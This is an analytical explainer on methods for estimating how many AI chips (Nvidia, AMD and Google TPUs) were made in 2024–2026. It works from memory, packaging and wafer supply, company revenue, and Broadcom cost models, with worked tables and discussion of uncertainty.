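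Buyers also stockpile memory, so dividing the HBM sold in a quarter by the memory in one accelerator can count chips that nobody has yet built. Chinese companies stocked up before US export controls on HBM took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks that month alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion, in a quarter when the whole market was worth about $7.5 billion. Nvidia also keeps a reserve of memory. It reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's middle assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of this was HBM, enough for some 330,000 B300s at $15 a gigabyte.

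Counting in gigabytes avoids the price problem. SemiAnalysis's March report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That puts HBM demand for 2026 at about 4.3 billion gigabytes or slightly more.

Morgan Stanley's May forecast is consistent with this figure. Its 7.5 million B300s and Rubins, at 288 gigabytes each, and its 2 million H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, would use about 2.4 billion gigabytes. The remainder would allow about 280 gigabytes for each of the 6.7 million accelerators that the bank expected from other companies, nearly as much as a B300 carries. If those accelerators carry less, the memory supply would have allowed a higher forecast.

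These calculations change quickly as plans for future chips change. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin. By the end of June, Nvidia had replaced the original four-die design with one half the size, according to SemiAnalysis, as reported in 李 (2026), *SemiAnalysis：英伟达Rubin平台的冰与火* ("Nvidia's Rubin platform: ice and fire"). If the memory per package also halves, the same HBM supply will equip twice as many packages.

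### How much of each input AI chips use

Epoch AI uses these formulas in reverse, as it does the one for packaging. It calculates how much of each input the chips needed and divides that by world supply. For logic, it estimates world supply by assuming that TSMC makes 90% of all wafers at 5 nm and below.

| Input | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
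| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% |
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% |

TrendForce's estimates of HBM shares are similar to Epoch AI's for Nvidia (68%) but higher for AMD (10%, against 7%), and its figures for the four companies total 95%.

An earlier Epoch AI release gave somewhat different shares for the same year, with over 90% of both packaging and HBM and about 12% of logic. Much of the difference comes from the supply estimates. The earlier version assumed that TSMC makes the logic dies 16 weeks before a chip ships, while the later one assumes ten, and it measured supply over periods that began in the autumn of 2024, when capacity was lower. It therefore counted 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers and 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with about 3.8 million and 644,000 in the later version. Dividing the later version's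 demand by the earlier version's supply gives 11–12% for logic and 90–97% for packaging, so the choice of period alone could account for the change in both.

These shares can expose an overcount. If the chips that Epoch AI thinks the four companies made had needed more HBM than the world produced, at least one of its estimates would be wrong. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, and in 2025 demand exceeded supply in about 5% of them for HBM and almost none for CoWoS. The test is weaker for single quarters, which depend more on assumptions about timing, so Epoch AI advises readers to trust the annual totals over a surprising quarterly figure. The test is of little use for logic, because the four companies' chip counts could be several times too high and still fit within the world's supply of wafers.

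### How the binding input moved

An estimate based on capacity is informative only if it uses the input that limits production. If the industry had made only B300s in 2025, there would have been enough memory for 7.7 million, enough packaging capacity for 9.8 million, and enough TSMC 5 nm wafers for about 43 million. The limiting input has changed about once a year.

Packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. HBM was tight then too, but they used only 64–68% of the supply during 2024. Their share rose to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is less certain because Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to export controls, which removed most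 Chinese demand, and to the US designers' move to chips with more memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market doubled.

Logic wafers were a different kind of constraint from packaging and HBM, because AI chip designers could get more of them by outbidding other customers. TSMC's advanced lines were busy, but the designers used only 10% of the output, and phone and PC makers used most of the rest. AI chips already used most of the supply of packaging and HBM, and more output had to wait for new factories. A low share shows that an input has other buyers, but they may not give up their supply.

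By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought 3 nm wafers had become the main bottleneck. They expected AI products to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3, and the CPUs and network switches that go into the same racks were all moving to 3 nm, which Google's latest TPUs already used. TSMC could not add much capacity quickly because it lacked cleanroom space, so more wafers for one customer would mean fewer for another.

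They also estimated the effect of moving wafers from phones to AI. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and a quarter of these would produce about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure is about a third of the 20 Blackwells per wafer calculated above for 5 nm. It may be lower because it allows for low early yields, or for the 3 nm CPUs and switches that a Rubin rack also needs.

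With those rates, 3 nm wafers give a much more useful ceiling for 2026 than 5 nm wafers did for 2025. If TSMC made 175,000 a month throughout 2026 and AI took 60%, the wafers would supply roughly 8 million Rubins or 17 million TPU v7s, with none set aside for CPUs and switches. Morgan Stanley's May forecast includes 8.8 million accelerators other than B300s and H200s, some of them still on 5 nm. The ceiling is no more than about twice that forecast, whereas in 2025 it was ten times the number of Blackwells shipped. The 3 nm ceiling still covers only part of the year's output, since Blackwell is made on 5 nm and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin in 2026.

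Later evidence supports the claim that 3 nm wafers were in short supply, but it is less clear whether this was the main shortage. In June, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, the company added another 3 nm factory to its plans, with production to start in 2028. Chiam and colleagues had described the CoWoS shortage as easing, but Chen found that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all in short supply in September. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

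Several inputs to chip production can run short together because suppliers plan around one another. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make, as Chiam and colleagues point out, so it sizes CoWoS capacity to match its 3 nm output. When the two match, chip counts based on packaging and on 3 nm wafers should be similar, and a large gap would suggest an error in the inputs to one of the counts.

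The limit on chip production may already be shifting again. According to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* ("SemiAnalysis's founder in depth"), SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, told a conference on 23 October that substrates, the boards on which TSMC mounts the finished assembly, were among the tightest constraints. Japanese suppliers had been cautious about expanding. Epoch AI's model includes substrates only as part of a fixed cost per chip, so a shortage would not appear in any of its three shares.

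## Estimates from Nvidia's and AMD's revenue

A company books revenue when it sells a finished product, so an analyst who counts chips from revenue doesn't need to know which component was scarce or how many packages fit on a wafer. The analyst needs prices instead. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's and AMD's chips this way, one model at a time:

chips = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average selling price

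Nvidia publishes more than AMD does. It has released figures close to its revenue from AI chips, but no price list and only scattered remarks about each chip's share of sales.

### Removing revenue that is not from chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026, the year to January 2026, was $193.7 billion, according to its quarterly table. Finance chief Colette Kress told investors on the February earnings call that just over $31 billion of this came from networking gear, such as switches and cables. Nvidia classes the remaining $162.3 billion as compute.

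Nvidia's compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue. At 97%, Nvidia's hardware revenue for fiscal 2026 was $157.4 billion. Skipping both deductions and dividing the full $193.7 billion by the same prices would overcount chips by 23%.

Server parts are harder to remove. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, and revenue from the other parts of those servers also counts as compute. One cost breakdown puts the price of a server with eight H100s 38% above the price of its GPUs, so other parts make up about 28% of the server's price. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers brought in 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Together, these figures put server parts at 5.5% of data-centre revenue, and some of that belongs under networking.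 Epoch AI doesn't subtract this amount, but sets its price ranges wide enough to cover it. "Price" in its model therefore means Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which can be higher than the price of a bare chip.

### Price ranges

| Chip | Year of sale | Epoch AI's price range | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 67,000–100,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 29,000–37,000 |
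| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 31,000–40,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 33,000–45,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 67,000–100,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | 77,000–100,000 |
| B200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | 24,000–30,000 |
| B300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | 20,000–26,000 |

Published prices for the H100 vary a lot. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the price between $25,000 and $40,000, while SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times in September 2024 that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 starts above SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI raised its range partly to allow for server revenue and partly because Nvidia's round totals for the Hopper generation imply an average of $25,000. Its Hopper count therefore isn't fully independent of Nvidia's disclosure.

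Sources disagree less about the H20's price. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 a card in early 2024, and analysts later estimated that Nvidia had sold about a million that year for over $12 billion.

Most B200s reach customers in a GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack's price covers networking, which made up 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025. Epoch AI treats this figure as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the price. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's prices leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI estimated $35,000–40,000 from the evidence, then widened the range by $2,000 at each end, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

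The B300's extra 96 gigabytes of memory cost about $1,440 at $15 a gigabyte. If Nvidia earns a 75% gross margin on that memory, it adds nearly $5,800 to the chip's price. HSBC's rack prices imply that the B300 sells for about 15% more than the B200, and Epoch AI uses a premium of 10–20%. Apple reportedly paid $51,000–55,000 per GPU, which is above Epoch AI's range, but that figure includes the whole rack and Apple is a small customer in this market.

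### The product mix

Epoch AI divides revenue among chip models mainly by using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter it made up "nearly 70%" of compute. Sales of the B300 had reached "tens of billions" by July 2025, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. The B300's share rose to two-thirds in the following quarter.

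These remarks use different totals. On the February 2026 call, Kress said that Grace Blackwell systems had supplied about two-thirds of data-centre revenue, which is $41.5 billion of that quarter's $62.3 billion. Two-thirds of compute revenue alone would be $34.2 billion. Confusing the two totals would change an estimate for that quarter by the equivalent of about 170,000 B300s. The Grace Blackwell share also excludes Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia sold without its Grace CPU.

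Some products are never discussed in enough detail to estimate their sales. Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, to zero, although one analyst forecast $2–3 billion for 2023. Its model therefore attributes any L40 revenue to other chips.

### Fiscal 2026 in numbers

The table below divides the $157.4 billion of hardware revenue among four groups of chips. Nvidia disclosed the H20's $4.6 billion. The other amounts are simplifications. The table assigns about 10% to the H100 and H200, which made up 15–20% of sales in early 2025 and less later, and splits the rest equally between the B200 and B300. Each central price is the geometric mean of Epoch AI's price range.

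| Chip | Revenue | Central price | Chips | Chips across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.40 million | 0.35–0.46 million |
| H100 and H200 | $15.8 billion | $25,600 | 0.62 million | 0.53–0.72 million |
| B200 | $68.5 billion | $37,200 | 1.84 million | 1.63–2.08 million |
| B300 | $68.5 billion | $43,200 | 1.59 million | 1.40–1.80 million |
| Total | $157.4 billion | | 4.45 million | 3.9–5.1 million |

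The equal split between the B200 and B300 has little effect on the total, though it looks like the weakest assumption. The total would be about 6% higher if every Blackwell had been a B200 and about 6% lower if every one had been a B300. Mistakes about the revenue from cheaper chips affect the total more. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the B300 to the H20 adds about 65,000 chips, because the same money buys nearly four times as many H20s.

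### From price ranges to a 90% interval

Price is the main uncertainty in estimating how many Hopper chips Nvidia has sold outside China. Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share in each period and got about $126 billion up to October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Both prices are plausible, and the gap between the two counts is larger than all the Hopper sales in the fiscal 2026 table. The $126 billion may also be too high, since it could include server parts, L40s or software.

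Adding up the best and worst cases for every chip, as the last column of that table does, exaggerates the uncertainty unless all the prices are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as a price or a product's share of revenue, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

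Adding a 10% premium to the bottom of the B200's price range and a 20% premium to the top gives a B300 price of $36,300–50,400. Epoch AI's range for the B300 is narrower, $38,000–49,000, because its calculation lets the B200's price and the premium vary independently, and they rarely reach the same extreme together.

If each price range is treated as a 90% interval and the four prices vary independently, the total for fiscal 2026 is about 4.1–4.8 million chips. If all four prices were too high or too low together, the interval would be roughly 3.9–5.1 million. The correct width is somewhere between the two, because Epoch AI derives the B300's price from the B200's, so an error in the B200's price carries over to the B300's.

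A simulation's uncertainty interval covers only the errors that the analyst has put into it, so it can't reveal a bug in the code. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its Nvidia code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than it intended. Correcting the mistake produced more H100s and H200s than an outside figure suggested Nvidia had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed. Because the model has now been fitted to that outside figure, the figure is a weaker test of it.

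### AMD's added step

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI accelerators in a data-centre segment that also includes EPYC server CPUs, and it rarely says how much comes from each. An analyst therefore has to estimate Instinct's revenue before using it to estimate the number of chips sold.

For 2024 there are two disclosures to work from. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the MI300 series had passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI assumed a share for the first quarter and interpolated the third and fourth so that the year came to about $5 billion. There was no such total to constrain its quarterly shares for 2025:

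| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Instinct's share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | about 30% | about $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | about 36% | over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | about 42% | about $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | about 47% | about $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
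| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.3 billion |

The share fell in early 2025 because US export controls in April blocked the MI308, AMD's version for China, and because demand for the new MI325X was weaker than AMD had expected. The export controls also led to an $800 million charge. Sales recovered in the third quarter with the MI350 series, but Epoch AI is unsure by how much. Elsewhere in the same documentation, it gives that quarter's share as 35–50%. The three quarters together come to $3.8–5.3 billion. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI later used a central estimate of about $7.2 billion.

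Uncertainty about prices widens the range further. Epoch AI puts the MI300X at $10,000–15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000, and the MI325X at $10,000–20,000. If MI325Xs made up 30% of Instinct revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and MI300Xs the rest, the estimate runs from 50,000 chips (low revenue figure, high prices) to 130,000 (high revenue figure, low prices), or 2.6 times as many. The equivalent ratio for Nvidia's fiscal 2026 was 1.3.

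The mix of models matters more with newer chips. The MI350X sells for $22,000–25,000, so $1 billion buys 40,000–45,000 of them but 50,000–100,000 MI325Xs. In the third quarter of 2025, when AMD was switching from the MI325X to the MI350X, a wrong guess about the mix could have changed the estimated count by half.

The count for 2024 is better supported, since de Vries-Gao reached a similar one from packaging capacity. Dividing $5 billion by his 393,000 MI300-series chips gives an average price of $12,700, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for the MI300X. The match is approximate because AMD would have sold some of the chips packaged in late 2024 in 2025, and 2024's sales included most of the 44,500 MI300As in the El Capitan supercomputer, which cost only $6,000–7,500 each.

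### From chips sold to chips made

Revenue gives the number of chips sold in a period. To estimate how many chips a company made, Epoch AI moves each sale back to the quarter when production used the inputs, then adds the company's unsold chips. It assigns 77% of a quarter's logic wafers to the previous quarter, and two-thirds of its packaging and memory.

Epoch AI estimates the number of unsold chips by dividing the value of the inventory by the cost of making one unit. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. Reuters reported that about 700,000 H200s were in stock at the end of 2025. At $3,480 each, they had cost about $2.45 billion to make, or 28% of the value of the finished goods. They outnumber the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold during fiscal 2026, according to the calculation above.

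Nvidia didn't make them all at the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes that it finished 15% in the first quarter of 2025, 22% in the second, 45% in the third and 18% in the fourth. The reasoning is that Nvidia was unlikely to hold popular chips for long, but was also cutting H200 production late in the year to make room for Blackwell. Applying the packaging lag to those shares gives this timeline:

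| Quarter | H200s finished | H200s entering packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | – | 70,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 105,000 | 138,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 154,000 | 261,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 315,000 | 189,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 126,000 | 42,000 |

On these assumptions, only 6% of the stock entered packaging in the quarter when Reuters counted it. Assigning all 700,000 to that quarter would greatly overstate how much packaging capacity Nvidia was using at the time.

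It isn't clear what happened to the stock afterwards. Peddie reported in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that Hopper sales to China stayed below 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That is less than $890 million, or at most about 40,000 H200s at $22,000 each. Nvidia may have sold the rest elsewhere or kept them.

Subtracting the H200s leaves $6.35 billion of Nvidia's finished goods. If all of that was B200s, at a production cost of about $6,400 each, Nvidia had another 990,000 chips in stock. But the inventory also includes gaming chips and other products. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs make up 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory, based on their share of revenue. If GPUs made up 75% of the $8.8 billion, subtracting the H200s from that amount leaves enough for only 650,000 B200s.

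Unfinished chips need a further assumption, because some have used only a logic wafer while others already have their memory and packaging. Since packaging and final assembly take longer than testing and dicing the wafer, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had reached packaging, with a range of 55–82%.

The adjustment is much rougher for AMD. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished chips because most of them later appeared in sales for the first quarter of 2026, which it could already estimate. It adds finished goods, which were worth $2.5 billion in March 2026. It estimates that Instinct accelerators made up 15% to 70% of this inventory, so those in stock could have cost between $375 million and $1.75 billion.

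### The filings of 2026

In May 2026, Nvidia began dividing its data-centre revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Both groups buy GPUs and networking gear, so the new categories can't replace the old ones for counting chips.

NVIDIA (2026) still split data-centre revenue for the quarter to April into $60.4 billion from compute and $14.8 billion from networking. If hardware was again 97% of compute revenue and Nvidia had sold only B300s, that would correspond to 1.2–1.5 million of them. The August press release, NVIDIA (2026), reported $89.0 billion for the data-centre segment without separating compute from networking. For the quarter to October, NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) breaks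 down into $60.1 billion from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from ACIE. Analysts now have to look for the compute figure in the longer documents published with the results, or extrapolate it.

Extrapolating networking's share of data-centre revenue adds a modest error. The share rose from 16% in fiscal 2026 to 20% in the April quarter. Compute revenue in the October quarter was $86.1 billion if the share was still 20%, or $80.7 billion if it had reached 25%. The difference corresponds to about 125,000 B300s, or 6% of the quarter's chips.

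The inventory adjustment has also grown. Nvidia's total inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July. If three-quarters of the increase was for GPUs, that share would equal the cost of nearly a million B300s at roughly $7,800 each (the B200's cost plus the extra memory). The number of unsold chips is probably lower, because some of the increase may be memory waiting for assembly, and higher memory prices raise the inventory's value without adding chips.

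Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the period includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer. Adjusted to the usual 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, an increase of only 4%. An analyst who spreads the revenue over calendar quarters without correcting for the extra week will overestimate the growth in chip sales.

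The price of Rubin is a bigger unknown than any of these. Nvidia shipped its Vera Rubin racks in the October quarter but gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The nearest thing to a price is Kress's estimate, quoted by Peddie, that each generation of equipment at a planned data-centre site in Ohio could represent about 1.5 million GPUs, or $150–200 billion of revenue for Nvidia. That is $100,000–133,000 per GPU, more than twice the top of Epoch AI's range for the B300.

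The figure is a poor guide to Rubin's price. It probably includes networking, and the first data centres on the site should open in fiscal 2029, when Nvidia may be selling a later generation. Kress also didn't specify whether a "GPU" meant a package or a die. But the choice of price greatly affects the estimate, since $10 billion of compute revenue is about 230,000 chips at the B300's central price and 100,000 at the bottom of Kress's range.

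## Estimates of custom chips from cost models

Google and Amazon keep most of the AI chips they design, using some themselves and renting out the rest, so there is no market price to divide revenue by to estimate the number of chips. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, but the US chip company Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter, which helps in estimating how many TPUs are made.

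Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue comes from Google and divides it by a modelled price:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom chips' share × Google's share ÷ price per chip

price per chip = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

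### Google's spending with Broadcom

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips as well as custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs. Its executives have put the XPU share at 65–70%. In fiscal 2024, AI revenue was $12.2 billion, so XPUs brought in $8–8.5 billion. The main XPU customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

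For 2025, Epoch AI had no figure from Meta to subtract and used analysts' estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of XPU revenue:

$20 billion × 65% × 90% = $11.7 billion, or roughly $12 billion

Google's capital spending gives a rough check. It grew by about 75% in 2025, and if TPU spending grew at the same rate, Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs that year. Other analysts estimate $11–13 billion.

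Google's share is hard to check because Broadcom doesn't name all its customers. Counterpoint Research reported in 2025 that Broadcom's three existing XPU customers were believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance. If ByteDance was already buying in 2024, subtracting only Meta's spending counts ByteDance's spending as Google's. Counterpoint also understood that a new fourth customer, with an order of around $10 billion, was OpenAI. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that the customer was Anthropic and that the order was for 400,000 of Google's TPUs. An analyst who relied on Counterpoint's account would have left those chips out of the TPU count.

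### Production cost and margin

Epoch AI estimates a chip's production cost by adding up the costs of the logic die, the memory, TSMC's packaging, and other parts such as the circuit board and power delivery. Memory can be the largest item. Patel and colleagues report that the TPU v7 has as much memory as Nvidia's GB200. At $15 a gigabyte, that memory costs $2,880, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole chip.

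The table shows the results for the four most recent Google chips in Epoch AI's cost model. The speeds come from Google's published specifications, and the last two columns show what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent it all on one type of chip.

| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | Speed (H100e) | Chips for $12 billion | Compute for $12 billion (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
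| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.2 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.9 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

The price depends heavily on Broadcom's margin, which Epoch AI puts between 50% and 65%. A v6e that costs $1,750 to make sells for $3,500 at the bottom of that range and $5,000 at the top. For $12 billion, Google would get 3.4 million chips at the lower price, 43% more than the 2.4 million it would get at the higher one. By comparison, changing Google's share of XPU revenue from 90% to 85% lowers the count by less than 6%.

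Broadcom has only hinted at its margin on custom chips. In early 2024, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, which was then around 75%. In 2025, the company said that margins on custom chips were lower than its overall margin, and hinted that they were below the margin of its semiconductor business, which was in the mid-to-high 60s. UBS estimated 55%. On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said that AI margins would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other chips. Epoch AI takes this to mean about 60–65%.

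Tan has an incentive to give investors a high figure. If the true margin is lower than Epoch AI assumes, Google paid less per chip and got more chips for its money. An error in the margin shifts the estimates for every TPU model in the same direction, so it doesn't average out when they are added up.

Outside price estimates agree well for the older chips. One research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. But it put the v7 at $8,000, while another analyst estimated $13,000 and The Information reported $12,000. At $8,000, the count of v7s would be 50% higher than at Epoch AI's median price.

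If a v7 costs $4,600–5,500 to make, as the cost model estimates, a price of $8,000 would give Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, lower than the figures Tan rejected. To earn a 60% margin at that price, Broadcom would have to make the chip for $3,200, hardly more than the cost of its memory. The $12,000 estimate fits the other evidence much better.

### The product mix

Google's $12 billion would buy nearly three times as many v6es as v7s, so the product mix affects the count more than any other input. It also has the least public evidence behind it. Epoch AI relies mostly on conversations with industry experts and on the dates when Google announced each chip.

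Those dates are more informative for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia usually keeps making an old generation for several quarters after introducing a new one, whereas TPU production tends to switch quickly from one version to the next, as it did from the v5e to the v6e in late 2024. Google also now announces a TPU around the time that production ramps up. Production of different versions still overlaps somewhat because Google's cheaper chips for inference (running finished models), such as the v6e, follow a separate sequence from its larger training chips, such as the v5p and v7. Epoch AI assumes that v5p production stayed roughly level through fiscal 2025 while the v6e replaced the v5e.

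Epoch AI uses each chip's share of units, which is easy to confuse with its share of spending. If half the TPUs Google bought were v6es and half were v7s, the average price was $8,050 and $12 billion bought 1.5 million chips. If Google spent half the money on each, it bought nearly 2 million.

The mix affects estimates of compute differently. Choosing between the v6e and the v7 changes the number of chips by a factor of 2.9 but the compute by only about 17%, because the v7 costs about three times as much and is about two and a half times as fast. The choice between the v5e and the v6e matters more for compute, because the same money buys a third fewer v6es but three times the compute.

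### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after feedback from experts. The estimated number of chips rose by 5.28% and their total cost by 2.73%, but their computing capacity rose by 36%. Capacity rose more than the number of chips because the average TPU in the new estimate is about 29% faster than in the old one.

The experts thought that Google had moved to new models sooner than Epoch AI had assumed. In the revised model, v5e production ends by the end of 2024, the v6e becomes the main product by the first quarter of 2025, and the switch to the v7 begins in the third quarter. The v5p also has a larger share of 2024 production. Replacing slower chips with faster ones adds a great deal of compute. But the faster chips cost more, so the new mix alone would have reduced the number of chips Google could buy.

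Epoch AI lowered its margin assumptions at the same time, which had the opposite effect on the count. For the period after fiscal 2023, the range went from 50–70% to 50–65%. At the middle of each range, this lowers the estimated price of each chip by about 6% and raises the count by about 6%. For fiscal 2023, the middle of the range fell from 70% to 62.5%, which raises that year's count by 25%. The total changed little because the lower margins mostly offset the other revision.

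### TPUs in 2026

Epoch AI extended the method to early 2026 using Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter. It deducted 40% for networking, as Broadcom's management had suggested, and assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, or $5.46 billion. From this it estimated that Broadcom shipped 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter, of which 310,000 were v7s and 131,000 were v6es.

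The 90% interval for the total, 261,000–628,000, looks too wide, because its ends are exactly the sums of the corresponding ends of the v7 and v6e intervals. If the errors were independent, it would be roughly 310,000–570,000. An error in the margin would shift both counts in the same direction, but an error in the mix would shift them in opposite directions, since money spent on v7s isn't available for v6es.

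At Epoch AI's median prices, these chips would cost about $4.3 billion, well below $5.46 billion. Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters probably explains some of the difference, but its effect seems too small to explain all of it.

By the summer, TPU sales were much larger. Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to TIKR, an investment research site. Tan said custom accelerators made up 73% of this, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is $12.2 billion, more than Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025. Using the previous quarter's share of 60% would have given an estimate of $10 billion.

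If TPUs again made up 85% of XPU revenue and cost $12,000 each, Broadcom sold about 860,000 of them. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total compute of these chips doubled to 2 million H100e, an average of 2.5 H100e per chip. A TPU v7 provides only 2.3 H100e, so the estimate must include some of the newer and faster TPU v8i, which Broadcom had begun to ship.

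Several changes in Google's business are making the method less reliable. One is that Broadcom now sells TPUs to other companies in finished racks, which is why Anthropic's 400,000 chips came to about $10 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. That is $25,000 per chip, about twice the price Google pays. Dividing the $10 billion by Google's price of $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than double the real number. To avoid this error, an analyst has to know how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from racks and how Broadcom divides that revenue between XPUs and networking.

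Anthropic also agreed to rent another 600,000 v7s from Google's cloud business. In Broadcom's revenue, these count as ordinary purchases by Google, so the usual price applies. The chips Anthropic uses therefore have to be estimated at two prices, depending on who owns them.

Outside sales of TPUs are likely to grow. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them (Parekh, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, said demand came from nearly 100 customers (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace*, 2026). More sales should eventually lead to published prices, which would reduce the need for a cost model.

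Broadcom's other customers are growing too. Broadcom shipped OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, in its third fiscal quarter. The bank HSBC had expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78% in 2026. If Google's share was 78% in the third fiscal quarter, the count of 860,000 TPUs above falls to about 790,000.

Google also has a second partner, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, whose TPUs do not appear in Broadcom's revenue. MediaTek is responsible for the TPU v8t, which had not shipped when Broadcom began delivering the v8i, according to Tan. Based on Morgan Stanley's May wafer allocations, counting only Broadcom's TPUs would miss about 12% of the year's TPU packaging, and somewhat more if many of Broadcom's wafers were for other customers.

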